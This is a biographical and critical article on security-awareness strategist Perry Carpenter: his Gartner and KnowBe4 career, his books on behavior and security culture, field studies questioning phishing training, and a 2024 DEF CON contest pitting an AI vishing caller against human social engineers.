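# Perry Carpenter: from Gartner security analyst to KnowBe4 strategist on AI deception

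## From programmer to Gartner analyst, and the move to KnowBe4 in 2017

Perry Carpenter is an American security practitioner, author and podcaster who works on how criminals deceive people inside organizations and what employers can do about it. He started as a programmer, then ran security training programs for large companies' staff. He later became an analyst at Gartner, a research and advisory company, where he rated firms that sell such training. Since 2017 he has worked for one of those firms, KnowBe4. His title is now Chief Deception Strategist, according to Fowler's *Perry Carpenter KB4-CON 2026 Q&A* (2026), an interview on the company's own blog.

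Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up information, money or access, rather than getting it by breaking software. For example, someone might phone an employee, claim to be from the IT department and ask for a password. The false story is called the pretext. Phishing is social engineering by fraudulent message, usually an email that appears to come from a bank, a supplier or a boss and asks the reader to click a link, open a file or send a payment.

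Kevin Mitnick, a former hacker who became KnowBe4's Chief Hacking Officer, argued in his foreword to Carpenter's *Transformational Security Awareness* (2019) that no software can protect a system against a pretext. That is too strong, since email filters stop a lot of phishing and some login methods make a stolen password useless. But some phishing emails get past the filters, and email filters don't screen phone calls.

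Security awareness training, the industry's response, teaches employees to recognize and resist such tricks, mostly through short videos, interactive lessons and quizzes. Gartner's *Security Awareness Computer-Based Training Reviews and Ratings* also counts simulated attacks as part of the market. In simulated phishing, an employer sends its staff a harmless fake scam email and records who clicks. People who fall for it typically get a short lesson on what they missed, and the employer repeats the test over the following months to see whether fewer people click. KnowBe4 sells the lessons and the fake emails together.

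### From law school to corporate security

Carpenter came to computing after several false starts. In The CyberWire's *Career Notes 4.30.23* (2023), he recalls that he entered college to study musical composition but found it took more discipline than he had. He then considered linguistics, until a professor warned him that he would have to wait for somebody to die to get a job. He earned bachelor's degrees in philosophy and biblical studies and then spent a couple of years in law school, according to an interview excerpted in Sjouwerman's *Perry Carpenter Interviews with Safety Detectives* (2021), but left without a law degree.

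Carpenter interned as a programmer at J.B. Hunt, the trucking company, while starting a master's degree in computer science. The company offered him a job at the salary he would have earned with the degree, so he stopped studying. Walmart then hired him to write an email system for its stores and clubs. According to his account in The CyberWire, Walmart instead put him on a large team building an online competitor to Amazon on his first day, and he returned to the email system only after that team had launched the Sam's Club site.

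In an interview with the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit on whose board he has served, Carpenter calls email and directories his "gateway into security". A company's email system depends on lists of its employees and the groups each one belongs to. Whoever maintains those lists also decides who may open what, which is the job of identity and access management, a branch of security. Carpenter did more security work at Alltel, a telephone company, and says he came to love the human side of security there.

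He also held a security job at Fidelity Information Services, which supplies technology to banks. The Org's *Perry Carpenter*, a secondary profile, gives his title as Head of IT Security Communications. It is unclear where this job falls in his career, because KnowBe4 listed it in 2017 beside Alltel and Walmart without dates, and Carpenter's 2023 account omits it, going straight from Alltel to Gartner.

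Carpenter began running awareness programs during these years. In the acknowledgments of his 2019 book, he thanks a colleague for helping to push one forward "in the 2006-ish timeframe", and three others for creating and running a large program under heavy internal pressure and outside scrutiny. He names neither employer and gives no results, so the passage is evidence that he did this work but not that the programs succeeded. He also holds a master's degree in information assurance, roughly the management of information security, from Norwich University in Vermont, where he studied from 2006 to 2008, according to The Org.

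In 2026, Carpenter told Fowler that he was first drawn to deception about 25 years earlier, when he noticed that companies kept spending on technology while attackers kept exploiting the people. He says he is not a trained psychologist, but he has read widely in behavioral science and taken classes in theatrical hypnosis and pickpocketing because he thinks they all come down to steering attention and framing what a person sees.

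Carpenter makes a commercial version of the same argument in the 2021 interview. He says that spending on security technology and the number of data breaches have both risen for two decades, yet only about 3% of the money goes to the "human layer", which is KnowBe4's business. He cites no source for the 3%. Breaches could also have risen because there is far more data online to steal, and even a real gap in spending would not show that training is the right way to fill it.

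### Gartner and the Magic Quadrant

An industry analyst studies a technology market and advises the companies that buy in it. Gartner's clients could phone Carpenter and ask which training vendor suited them. Vendors also came to him for advice.

Gartner's best-known product is the Magic Quadrant, a report that scores the vendors in one market on two measures and plots them on a chart. The measures are ability to execute, roughly how well a company delivers today, and completeness of vision, or how well it understands where the market is going. Vendors strong on both are Leaders. Those strong only on execution are Challengers, those strong only on vision are Visionaries, and the rest are Niche Players. According to Wombat Security, a training vendor that Gartner rated, the scores took into account the product and the company's financial viability, pricing, sales, marketing and operations.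 Customer satisfaction weighed heavily in the execution score, and innovation in the vision score.

Gartner states in a disclaimer that these reports are opinions, not facts, and that it endorses no vendor. Richard Anderson, who edits the trade site NetSec.news, notes in *MediaPro Included in 2017 Gartner Magic Quadrant for Security Awareness* that many firms still use them to draw up a shortlist. Vendors who do well put out press releases, which are now the main public trace of Carpenter's work at Gartner.

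His biographies don't say when he joined Gartner, but he was there by the summer of 2008. Jacob (2008), in *Novell Identity and Security Management Solutions positioned in the Leaders Quadrant*, cites a Magic Quadrant by Earl Perkins and Perry Carpenter dated August 15, 2008. It covered user provisioning, the software that creates an employee's accounts on arrival, changes them on promotion and removes them on departure. He was still covering that market two years later, when CA Technologies cited him as first author of the September 2010 edition.

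By the end of his time at Gartner, Carpenter was a research director. He led its work on security awareness, security culture and the management of phishing behavior, and mentored chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security. His colleague Andrew Walls first ran Gartner's Magic Quadrant for awareness training and, according to the vendor Security Mentor, wrote the October 2015 edition, which covered 22 companies. Carpenter's edition, written with Joanna Huisman and dated October 25, 2016, rated 19 vendors.

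Anderson, in *MediaPro Included in 2016 Gartner Magic Quadrant for Security Awareness CTB Vendors*, credits Carpenter with finding that the security awareness training market grew by more than 55% from 2014 to 2015. Gartner expected similar growth in 2016, to $240 million by the end of the year. These figures imply a market of about $155 million in 2015 and $100 million in 2014.

Those numbers call for caution because Gartner had published very different ones not long before. KnowBe4's *Get Real About User Security Training* quotes Walls as saying that awareness training brought in more than $1 billion a year worldwide and was growing by about 13%. Presumably Walls was counting every kind of training and Carpenter only the computer-based kind, though neither report of the figures explains the gap. Carpenter's numbers still support the narrower claim that companies were buying a lot more computer-based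 training in 2016 than two years earlier.

Carpenter and Huisman do not appear to have rated KnowBe4 a Leader in 2016, the year before Carpenter joined the company, though the evidence is indirect. A blogger who signs as Jon has posted three undated lists of Leaders. One includes Wombat "the fifth year in a row", which dates it to 2018, and another matches the five Leaders of 2017. The third names ten companies and so appears to be from 2016, and KnowBe4 is not among them. KnowBe4's announcements from early 2017 also list rankings by *Inc.* magazine, Deloitte and others but no Leader placement from Gartner, which the company advertised promptly once it had one. It remains unknown which lower quadrant KnowBe4 occupied in 2016, or whether it was one of the 19 companies rated.

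### The move to KnowBe4

KnowBe4 announced Carpenter's appointment in a post dated March 25, 2017, *KnowBe4 Appoints Former Gartner Research Analyst Perry Carpenter as Chief Evangelist* (Sjouwerman, 2017). Stu Sjouwerman founded the company, which is based in the Tampa Bay area of Florida, and was then its chief executive. Carpenter became Chief Evangelist and Strategy Officer, a new position. In the software business, an evangelist argues in public for an approach and, less directly, for the company that sells it.

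Carpenter's new role was to strengthen innovation and change how KnowBe4 approached the human side of security. Sjouwerman praised him for having run awareness programs at several Fortune 500 companies and for having analyzed "the entirety of the market" at Gartner, and said he would help the firm do more business with larger enterprises. In KnowBe4 (2017), a release on the company's first-quarter results, Carpenter said he had learned at Gartner what challenges customers face and now meant to make KnowBe4 "the premier solution" for companies that want a security-aware workforce.

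KnowBe4 was already growing quickly when Carpenter arrived. It reported more than 8,000 customer accounts in January 2017, more than 8,500 organizations when it hired him and more than 9,500 by the end of that quarter. In January 2018, *KnowBe4 Explosive Year-Over-Year Sales Increase of 255% for Q4 2017* (Sjouwerman, 2018) reported a staff of 400 and a $30 million investment. The company gave its customer count as 28,000 in 2019 and now puts it above 70,000. These are all the company's own figures, and they are weak evidence of Carpenter's contribution, since it also reported that sales had risen for 15 quarters in a row before he joined.

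### An analyst goes to work for a vendor

Carpenter joined KnowBe4 five months after the 2016 Magic Quadrant, which covered the company's market. In the CyberWire interview, he says he had followed and advised KnowBe4 while at Gartner. Any such move raises the concern that an analyst who may later want a job with a vendor has a reason to rate it favorably.

Nothing on the record suggests that this happened. If the list of ten Leaders is from 2016, it is evidence to the contrary, because Carpenter and Huisman put about half of the vendors they rated in the top group but left out KnowBe4, his future employer. KnowBe4 became a Leader in October 2017, seven months after Carpenter left Gartner. That edition was stricter, with 12 vendors and five Leaders, and Wombat Security cites Huisman as its only author. She joined KnowBe4 in September 2019 as a senior vice president whose duties included relations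 with analysts, according to KnowBe4 (2019). Hiring two analysts from the same small field shows that the company valued people who knew Gartner from the inside, but it does not show that either of them skewed a rating.

A better-founded concern is what happens to an analyst's authority after the move. *The Fundamental Importance of Choice and Variety in Security Awareness Program Content* (Carpenter, 2018) illustrates this by drawing on his calls with Gartner clients who felt stuck with their training vendor. Their material had gone stale, suited only one kind of employee, or lacked a language they needed, or they had licensed too little and could not easily add more. He writes that he therefore "always recommended" at Gartner that vendors sell an "all you can eat" license, which gives a customer the whole library for one price. He retells Malcolm Gladwell's story of the consultant who taught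 food companies that there is no perfect spaghetti sauce, only perfect sauces. He then presents KnowBe4's Diamond package, which offers "all you can eat" access to what the company calls the world's largest library of awareness content, at a fraction of what he says most vendors charge for much less.

The reader has only Carpenter's word for what he said at Gartner, in a post written to sell the product that the advice favors. The advice may well be sound, and he may have given it to every vendor who asked. If so, KnowBe4 was selling what he had long thought customers should have, and it was natural for him to say so. The post also states, without data, that frustration with a limited library is the number one reason customers look at other vendors. That would be a useful observation from a working analyst, even unsourced, but it is closer to a sales argument when it comes from an officer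 of the company with the biggest library.

Carpenter sees his path as an advantage. He calls himself "a bit of an oddball" who has looked at awareness training as an employee who had to sit through it, a manager who designed it, an analyst who compared the vendors and now as part of a vendor. He has some grounds for this, since few people who sell training have run a program inside a large company, and fewer have listened to complaints from their competitors' customers. Some competitors seem to have trusted him too, since his 2019 book includes interviews with people from rivals such as MediaPRO and the InfoSec Institute, alongside one with Sjouwerman.

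In 2023 Carpenter told The CyberWire that he wanted to leave a body of work that would help people in the field whichever vendor they used. He acknowledged that what he learns might also end up in his employer's products.

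## Two books on behavior and security culture, 2019 to 2022

Carpenter published his first book, *Transformational Security Awareness*, two years after joining KnowBe4. In this manual for people who run awareness programs, he criticizes most programs for handing out information and expecting safe behavior to follow. He thanks Sjouwerman for letting him split his attention for six months while he wrote it. In 2021 the Cybersecurity Canon, a list of recommended books for security practitioners, admitted the book to its Hall of Fame, according to the author biography in Carpenter's second book.

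### The knowledge-intention-behavior gap

The book's thesis is that two things can go wrong between a lesson and a safe action. An employee may know a rule but not care enough to follow it, or may intend to follow it but do something else when rushed or distracted. Carpenter calls the two together the knowledge-intention-behavior gap. In *Security ABCs Part 1*, an episode of his podcast, Carpenter (2021) compares it to New Year's resolutions, which people make sincerely and drop within weeks as old habits return. Psychologists already called the second part the intention-behavior gap, and Carpenter applied the full chain to security training.

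He draws three "realities" from it. The first is "Just because I'm aware doesn't mean that I care," which he usually illustrates with speeding. According to TechTarget's *Security awareness programs that work against human nature will fail*, he told a conference in Boston that he had passed a 55 mph sign at 70 after an "internal risk assessment", aware of the limit but thinking he knew better.

The second is that a program that works against human nature will fail. Carpenter describes people as lazy, social and creatures of habit. He also uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Someone clearing an inbox before a meeting is mostly thinking fast, so advice to inspect every link depends on attention that people rarely give to email.

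The third is that what employees do matters more than what they know. Carpenter says on the podcast that a breach always comes down to somebody's action in the moment. "Always" is too strong, since attackers also get in through unpatched software without fooling anyone. But he is right that, with social engineering, a correct quiz answer doesn't help if the employee later types a password into a fake page.

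### Fogg's model and the password example

To close the gap, Carpenter borrows a model from BJ Fogg, a behavior scientist who reviewed the relevant parts of the book. In Fogg's model, a behavior happens when motivation, ability and a prompt to act coincide.

Carpenter, in *The Art and Science of Secure Behavior*, a slide presentation of the same ideas, works through the choice of a good password:

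- Motivation could come from understanding why passwords matter, from fear that the current one is too simple to be safe, or from knowing that the employer monitors password strength.
- Ability could mean knowing how to make a password that is both strong and memorable. It could also mean having a tool that picks the password and remembers it.
- The prompt could be an expiry notice, a lockout, a forced reset or a warning that hackers may have the old password.

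When people don't do what the program wants, Carpenter "debugs" the behavior by checking each element. Suppose staff keep choosing weak passwords despite a monthly reminder. He would first ask whether they see the reminder so often that they no longer notice it, and whether it arrives through the right channel. A message on the password-change page, unlike an email on some other day, reaches people when they can act on it. Then he would ask whether the task is still too hard, and whether most people could do it consistently at all. Few people can memorize dozens of strong passwords, so the fix is probably a password manager rather than another lesson. Last, he would look for a way to make the effort feel more worthwhile.

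A "power prompt" is a prompt that also raises motivation, makes the action easier, or both. A breach warning with a button that generates and stores a new password would do both.

The model is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't predict much. If a behavior fails, the model implies that one of the three elements was too weak, which could explain almost any failure. The model also describes an effective phishing email rather well. A message about a change to the vacation policy prompts the reader, gives a reason to care and asks for a single click. The attacker has also designed a power prompt, which the employer has to get the employee to resist.

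Carpenter takes the idea of a campaign from marketing. He wants employers to spread executive videos, newsletters, posters, short lessons and messages from managers over the year instead of giving one annual course, and to run simulated phishing throughout. He advises working on only two or three behaviors at a time. He also recommends nudges, such as a password strength meter, which steer a choice without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. He wants employers to recruit "culture carriers", employees whose example their colleagues will copy.

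### Kai Roer and *The Security Culture Playbook*

The first book has one chapter on culture, and the second, *The Security Culture Playbook* (2022), is entirely about it. Carpenter wrote the second with Kai Roer, who had worked on measuring security culture for more than a decade. In 2010 Roer created the Security Culture Framework, a three-step method: measure the culture, involve the right people and engage the staff. He founded CLTRe, pronounced "culture", in 2015, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *KnowBe4 to implement more statistical analysis capabilities related to KnowBe4 Research branch*.

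Roer was one of a dozen vendors Carpenter interviewed for the first book. They became colleagues two months after Carpenter finished that book's introduction. KnowBe4 (2019) announced on May 21, 2019 that it had bought Roer's company, CLTRe, which would continue as an independent subsidiary. SecurityWeek's *Awareness Training Firm KnowBe4 Acquires Awareness Measurement Firm CLTRe* places CLTRe in Oslo and says that the companies did not disclose the price. Roer later became KnowBe4's chief research officer. KnowBe4 owns the copyright to the *Playbook*, and Roer thanks the company for the writing time and the data.

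The *Playbook* aims to define the vague term "security culture." Carpenter's evidence in *The Security Culture Connection* is a survey of more than 1,000 security managers that KnowBe4 commissioned from Forrester Consulting.

 94% of them called a strong security culture a critical part of a good security program, but they gave about 750 different definitions of it. The most common kind of answer, from 29%, was compliance with security policies. Another 24% said awareness of security issues and 22% said a sense of shared responsibility. Carpenter and Roer define security culture as "the ideas, customs and social behaviors of an organization that influence its security", and divide it into seven dimensions:

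- Attitudes: what employees feel and believe about security rules and problems.
- Behaviors: what they do that affects security, directly or indirectly.
- Cognition: what they know and understand about security.
- Communication: how well the organization's channels support people in discussing security and reporting incidents.
- Compliance: whether they know the written policies and follow them.
- Norms: whether they know the unwritten rules and follow those.
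- Responsibilities: whether they see their own role as important to security.

### How KnowBe4 measures culture

CLTRe's survey has 28 items, four for each dimension. An algorithm turns the answers into seven scores for the organization, each from 0 to 100, and the overall score is their average. A score of 90 or more counts as excellent, 80 to 89 as good, 70 to 79 as moderate, 60 to 69 as mediocre and anything lower as poor.

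*The Security Culture Report 2022* (Roer, Petrič and colleagues, 2022), which lists Carpenter as an author, uses answers to the survey from 530,356 employees of 2,910 organizations, collected from 2019 to 2021. It excludes incomplete responses, responses finished in under two minutes, and organizations with fewer than ten valid answers. Hospitality and education scored lowest among industries, at 70, while insurance and technology scored 76. Regional averages ranged from 72 to 74.

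The sample is very large, but it comes entirely from KnowBe4 customers, who had already decided to pay for security training. Even the behavior score relies on what employees report about themselves and their workplace. Some of the groups are also small, such as hospitality, whose figure comes from nine organizations. The report's summary says in a heading that the pandemic improved security culture, but the text below it says that some industries got worse. Each employee contributed data only once, so a rise of a point or two between years may just reflect different people answering.

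The *Playbook* also grades programs by maturity. Carpenter's first book had four levels: satisfying a regulator, spreading information, shaping behavior and shaping culture. The newer model has five, which KnowBe4's *Introducing the Security Culture Maturity Model* (2022) describes. At level 1, a company does the minimum that a regulation or contract requires. At level 2, it trains new hires, repeats the training annually and may occasionally run simulated phishing. At level 3, it trains employees at least quarterly, runs simulated phishing regularly and provides tools for reporting suspicious email. At level 4, it uses data from its other security systems to coach people on many kinds of behavior. At level 5, it deliberately measures and shapes its unwritten rules, so that new employees pick up safe habits from existing staff.

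KnowBe4 assigns a company a maturity level by combining "culture maturity indicators", such as survey scores, clicks on simulated phishing, reports of suspicious email and the number of training modules taken. In one example, a company's basic awareness program points to level 2, its survey and observed behavior to level 3 and its phishing results to level 4. The model puts the company at level 3 overall.

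KnowBe4 calls the model evidence-based, but in the same paper it describes the results across several thousand organizations as a prototype and says its team was still working out the weights. The paper's central chart shows the likelihood of a breach falling as maturity rises, but it doesn't give breach counts for companies at each level. Because the number of training modules is one of the indicators, a customer can also look more mature partly by using more of KnowBe4's product, whether or not the training works.

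### Does training change behavior?

When KnowBe4 hired Carpenter in 2017, it stated that customers' average failure rate on simulated phishing fell from 15–20% to 1–2% after a year. Security Today's *Report Reveals Security Training Reduces Global Phishing Click Rates by 86%* (2025) gives KnowBe4's new starting figure as 33.1%, which an 86% reduction would bring to about 4.6%. Either untrained employees became nearly twice as likely to fall for phishing in eight years, or the starting figure depends heavily on which emails KnowBe4 sends and which customers it counts.

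Independent field studies have found much less. In the first very large one, published in 2022, Daniele Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich sent eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months to 14,000 employees at one company. Employees who got a training page after clicking later failed more often than those who got none. In a smaller follow-up in 2024, Lain's team found a slight benefit from training. But employees who only received emails warning of consequences for future failures did just as well, which suggests that the benefit came more from being reminded about phishing than from the training content.

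In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Between January and October 2023, the center sent simulated phishing in eight monthly rounds, using ten different emails. It randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, employees who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, those who clicked saw a lesson, either a static page or an interactive exercise, with advice that was either general or specific to the email. The lessons came from Proofpoint, a KnowBe4 competitor. Every employee also had to take an annual course with material from KnowBe4.

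The table gives the main results as odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of clicking on a later fake email, and a ratio above 1 means higher odds.

| Comparison in Ho and colleagues | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra 30 days since the annual KnowBe4 course | 0.998 | 0.996 to 1.000 |
| Lesson after a click, against no lesson | 0.905 | 0.863 to 0.950 |
| Completed an interactive lesson, against not completing one | 0.809 | 0.730 to 0.896 |
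| Each additional static lesson completed | 1.185 | 1.110 to 1.266 |

People who had recently taken the annual course clicked no less than those who had taken it longer ago. If the course gave protection that wore off, the recent group should have clicked less. This is the weakest part of the study for judging KnowBe4, because no group was randomly assigned to skip the course, so the comparison would miss a benefit that lasted all year. Earlier research makes such a benefit unlikely, since gains on security quizzes tend to vanish within about five months.

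The result for lessons after a click is more reliable because the center assigned them at random. Trained groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. In an organization of 20,000 people, that would mean about 340 fewer clicks each time an email went to everyone. An attacker may need only one click, and at the study's average failure rate of roughly one in eight, about 2,500 people would still click.

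One reason is that employees didn't read most of the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson did better later, but they chose to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. The static lessons have the opposite bias, because only employees who kept clicking phishing links could complete several.

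The study also shows why a falling click rate on a vendor's own tests is weak evidence. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about resetting an Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. A company could therefore cut its click rate from 31% to 2% in a year just by changing the email, without training anybody. Vendors can distort their figures this way without meaning to. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a study that sent more than 13,000 simulated emails during 2024, never showed a participant the same template twice. This stops people from memorizing a test, but it also lets the difficulty change from month to month. A control group that receives the same emails without the training solves the problem.

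The customers in a one-year average may also be unusual, because those who quit the program early have no one-year result. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that phishing experiments follow the reporting standard for randomized medical trials. It especially recommends a diagram of how many people researchers assigned, followed and analyzed, which would show if employees left midway or if someone excluded a department afterward. KnowBe4 doesn't provide such a diagram with its headline percentages.

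Some evidence is more favorable to training. In a study of 7,089 Korean organizations cited by Ho and colleagues, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents, though they may also have been better protected in other ways. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews a 2017 field experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher with 355 students and staff at a university. Ten days after training, a simulated phishing email asked for their login credentials. Mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about a request, worked better than further training in rules or no training. That fits Carpenter's argument against simply giving people more information, but the experiment used only one fake email and followed people for only ten days.

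### KnowBe4's reply

Roger Grimes, KnowBe4's "data-driven defense evangelist", replied to the San Diego study in *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* He acknowledges that he is biased, but says that such studies are limited and never run training the way KnowBe4 recommends, with both lessons and simulated phishing at least monthly. He cites data from 70,000 customers over ten years, among whom failure rates fell from more than 30% to under 5%. He adds that fewer than 3% of customers have had a data breach while with KnowBe4, whereas four in ten companies have one every year.

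He has a point about the program. UC San Diego Health sent its fake emails about monthly, but it required the KnowBe4 course only once a year, and the Proofpoint lessons reached only people who clicked. Nobody there tested monthly lessons for everyone. The customer data can't show whether such lessons work, because they lack an untrained comparison group. The breach figures are even harder to interpret, because Grimes doesn't explain how KnowBe4 learns of its customers' breaches, and companies that buy training probably spend more on other defenses. He also reports that about 90% of the audience at a Black Hat conference talk raised their hands to say that training works, but these were security professionals, many of whom run such programs.

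Carpenter's position partly matches the critics'. He had argued since 2019 that information alone doesn't change behavior, and employees who close a lesson within seconds illustrate his first reality. In a 2021 podcast episode, he warned that sending the same fake email repeatedly teaches people to avoid only that email, but he also said that simulated phishing, done with enough variety, was "demonstrably reducing risk". The San Diego and Zurich experiments tested varied phishing with immediate feedback, which is much closer to his behavior shaping than to an annual slideshow, and found a small benefit or none. These results support his view of information more than they support simulated phishing, his employer's main remedy.

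Carpenter's use of Fogg's model is more convincing if employers take ability as seriously as motivation. Ho and colleagues suggest spending on hardware login keys and on password managers that fill in a password only at the correct web address. If an employee lands on a fake login page, the password manager doesn't fill in the password, so the employee no longer has to spot the deception unaided.

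## Podcasts and the turn to AI deception, 2021 to 2024

Between his two books, Carpenter launched *8th Layer Insights*, a podcast about how people think and what that means for security. The CyberWire (2021), whose network distributes it, announced the first season on May 25, 2021. Engineers traditionally describe a computer network as seven layers, from the cables up to the applications, and jokingly call the person using it the eighth.

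Many episodes combine Carpenter's narration, interviews with several experts, and comic sketches. A September 2021 episode on awareness training included a mock commercial about "awareness minimus", a disease whose symptoms include "policy pinkeye". Carpenter opened the episode by criticizing security staff who say "you can't fix stupid" about colleagues who fall for phishing. He called the attitude arrogant and said it sets the security team against everyone else.

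Deception was among the show's subjects from the start. Podm8, a podcast directory, dates the second episode, on disinformation and conspiracy theories, to June 8, 2021. The third was about employee behavior, with BJ Fogg as a guest. The fourth, on July 6, introduced the psychology of deception with guests such as Rachel Tobac, who runs a company specializing in social engineering. Its show notes, in Goodpods' *Deceptionology 101* (2021), argue that deception is as old as recorded history but that technology now lets social engineers deceive "at scale". Carpenter made much the same argument about AI three years later, so his turn to deception was mostly a change of emphasis.

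### Magic, misdirection and folklore

Carpenter's interest in deception predates his career in security. In *Going Mental*, a podcast episode from August or early September 2021, he said he had loved the study of magic his entire life. He grew up watching the magician James Randi expose fake psychics on television.

His guest was Banachek, a mentalist, or magician who appears to read minds or bend metal by thought. As a teenager, Banachek joined a study of psychic phenomena at Washington University, which had received half a million dollars for the research. He and another young magician, Michael Edwards, faked psychic powers through about 180 hours of sessions. In 1982 they admitted the hoax at a press conference with Randi. Banachek says the researchers already believed in psychic powers and thought people with doctorates were too smart to be fooled by someone without one.

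Carpenter said that people watch a magician's hands when they know a card trick is coming, but don't look for a trick when they aren't expecting one. He thought this made a fake psychic's job much easier than a magician's.

He returned to the subject with Brian Brushwood, a magician who hosts a podcast about famous cons. In *World's Greatest Con* (Carpenter, 2022), the two discuss Brushwood's line that people fall for cons because they are human, not because they are stupid. Brushwood imagines staging a car crash with actors and fake blood. A driver who stopped to help would not be foolish, since that is the right response to a crash. Carpenter connects this to directing people's attention and framing what they see, two ideas he often talks about. He later gave Fowler the same reason for his hypnosis and pickpocketing classes.

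The staged crash illustrates a different failure from the knowledge-intention-behavior gap in Carpenter's first book. The driver does what a good person should do, but in a situation somebody has invented. An employee who helps a "colleague" locked out of an account may be in the same position. More motivation to be helpful would make things worse. The employee needs a way to check that the colleague is real.

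Carpenter's second podcast, *Digital Folklore*, was further from corporate training than his first. He made it with audio producer Mason Amadeus through his own company, 8th Layer Media. It was scheduled to launch on January 16, 2023, according to advance publicity on Play Podcasts. The plan, according to 8th Layer Media's *Digital Folklore*, was to alternate between elaborate sound-designed episodes and plainer interviews with academics and other experts.

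In the elaborate episodes of *Digital Folklore* (2022), Carpenter and Amadeus play versions of themselves in a continuing story. Voice actors play the other characters, including a sinister pawn shop owner, and real folklorists appear to explain things. The subjects include urban legends, absurd internet humor and the panics over creepy clowns that spread through hoaxes and social media. The second season ended on February 29, 2024.

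Folklore added falsehoods that can spread without a deliberate deceiver, which the episodes on cons had mostly left out. A con needs someone who knows the truth and hides it, but most people who pass on a rumor about clowns probably believe it, or at least enjoy it.

### First work on generative AI

Carpenter's earliest datable work on generative AI is from late 2023. *Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2023), an episode of *8th Layer Insights*, marked one year since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. An episode of *Digital Folklore* about false memories, trust and AI came out around the same time, by early December. He had probably been working on the subject for some months, because he mentions an AI course he took earlier that year and says he had wanted to make such an episode for a while.

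In the episode, Carpenter introduced ChatGPT as his co-host, using its new voice feature, and told listeners they might feel unsettled by how natural the conversation was. He also interviewed John Laudun, a folklorist who had trained a language model on conspiracy theories and urban legends to see how well it could invent new ones.

AI then became a regular subject. Two of the next eight episodes listed by Podbean have AI in the title. One covers how AI can deceive and be deceived, and the other asks whether anyone can tell that an AI wrote something. In May 2024 Carpenter presented KnowBe4's *Reality Hijacked*, a webinar on deepfakes and other synthetic media, and gave a short demonstration of AI systems that could make scam phone calls. Three months later, he tried these systems on strangers.

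### The John Henry contest

DEF CON is a hacker conference that meets every summer in Las Vegas. For more than a decade, its attendees have watched contestants sit in a soundproof booth, phone real companies and talk employees into giving away information. This is called vishing (voice phishing), or social engineering by telephone.

McKay describes the usual rules in *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks*. The organizers assign each team a target company well in advance so it can research the company and prepare a pretext. On the day, a referee controls the phone line. Objectives include finding out how staff lock up at night, which antivirus software they use and what they do with old keycards. Contestants may also try to get an employee to open a harmless web page that stands in for a phishing site. They may not ask for passwords or personal information, frighten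 anyone or pose as the police.

On August 10, 2024, the organizers added a match between people and a machine. According to IBM's *Scam (increasingly) likely*, they named it after John Henry, the American folk hero who beat a steam-powered drill. The human team was Stephanie "Snow" Carruthers, who leads IBM's training exercises for cyberattacks, and her husband JC, who runs a security consulting firm. Both have long experience of social engineering and organize the competition, but they had not competed in the booth for almost 11 years. Carpenter and Lisa Flynn, a human systems engineer, entered an AI calling system that used cheap commercial services. They prepared the pretexts, and the AI spoke on the calls.

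Each side had 22 minutes. The AI met 17 objectives and the humans met 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450.

Both results are possible because the objectives were worth different amounts. The humans averaged 125 points for each one they met, and the AI averaged about 85. Carpenter (2024), in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*, credits the humans' "amazing pretext", which let them go for valuable objectives at the start of a call, while the AI worked up to them. One more objective of average value would have put the AI ahead, and everyone in the room, including the other contestants, had assumed it was winning.

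The next day, Carpenter gave a talk at DEF CON about a chatbot that simulated a "virtual kidnapping", a scam in which the caller pretends to be holding someone's relative for ransom.

### What one round can show

After the match, Carpenter wrote that he had "just proved" that unsuspecting people are "super vulnerable to AI vishing", and that an AI caller could "DEFINITELY" perform at the level of an experienced social engineer. He added that the AI had passed the Turing test in the real world. He was more restrained on his podcast a few weeks later, where he called the match an experiment and a first test, and the result "pretty much even" (Carpenter, 2024, *Let's talk Social Engineering*).

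The match does show that AI vishing can work. A cheap system got unwarned employees to disclose 17 things that their employers would probably have preferred to keep private, and showing that something is possible doesn't require a control group. The match was also harder to rig than a vendor's demonstration, since it took place in front of an audience and against opponents who wanted to win.

"Super vulnerable" is a claim about how often people fall for such calls, and the match is too small a sample to estimate that. The 17 objectives can't be counted as separate tests, because someone who has already told a friendly caller about the antivirus software will probably answer the next question too. The sample is the number of people who picked up the phone, which can't have been many in 22 minutes. Suppose the AI spoke to five people and none suspected anything. Even if 45% of employees would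 normally notice something odd, five in a row would all miss it about one time in 20. A useful estimate would need many more calls and a count of everyone who refused to answer or hung up.

The comparison with human callers is also weak because the two sides used different pretexts, and by Carpenter's own account the pretext decided the match. A proper test would give a human and an AI the same pretext, assign companies to them at random and repeat the calls many times. This would separate the effect of the AI's conversation from the effect of a good story and an easy target. People invented the AI's stories too, so the AI's own contribution was to carry on a phone conversation, which is impressive but only part of what an experienced social engineer does.

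Carpenter argues that a better pretext is easy to add, so the next version would be stronger. That seems likely, but he had not tested it when he wrote.

The rules also barred contestants from asking for passwords, so the match doesn't show how many of these employees would have given one to the AI. Telling a stranger how the office gets rid of old keycards is a mistake, but many people who would do that might still refuse to give out a password.

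The Turing test is a different exercise. In the version that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is the machine. The judge is suspicious from the start and can ask anything. The machine does well if judges often choose wrongly.

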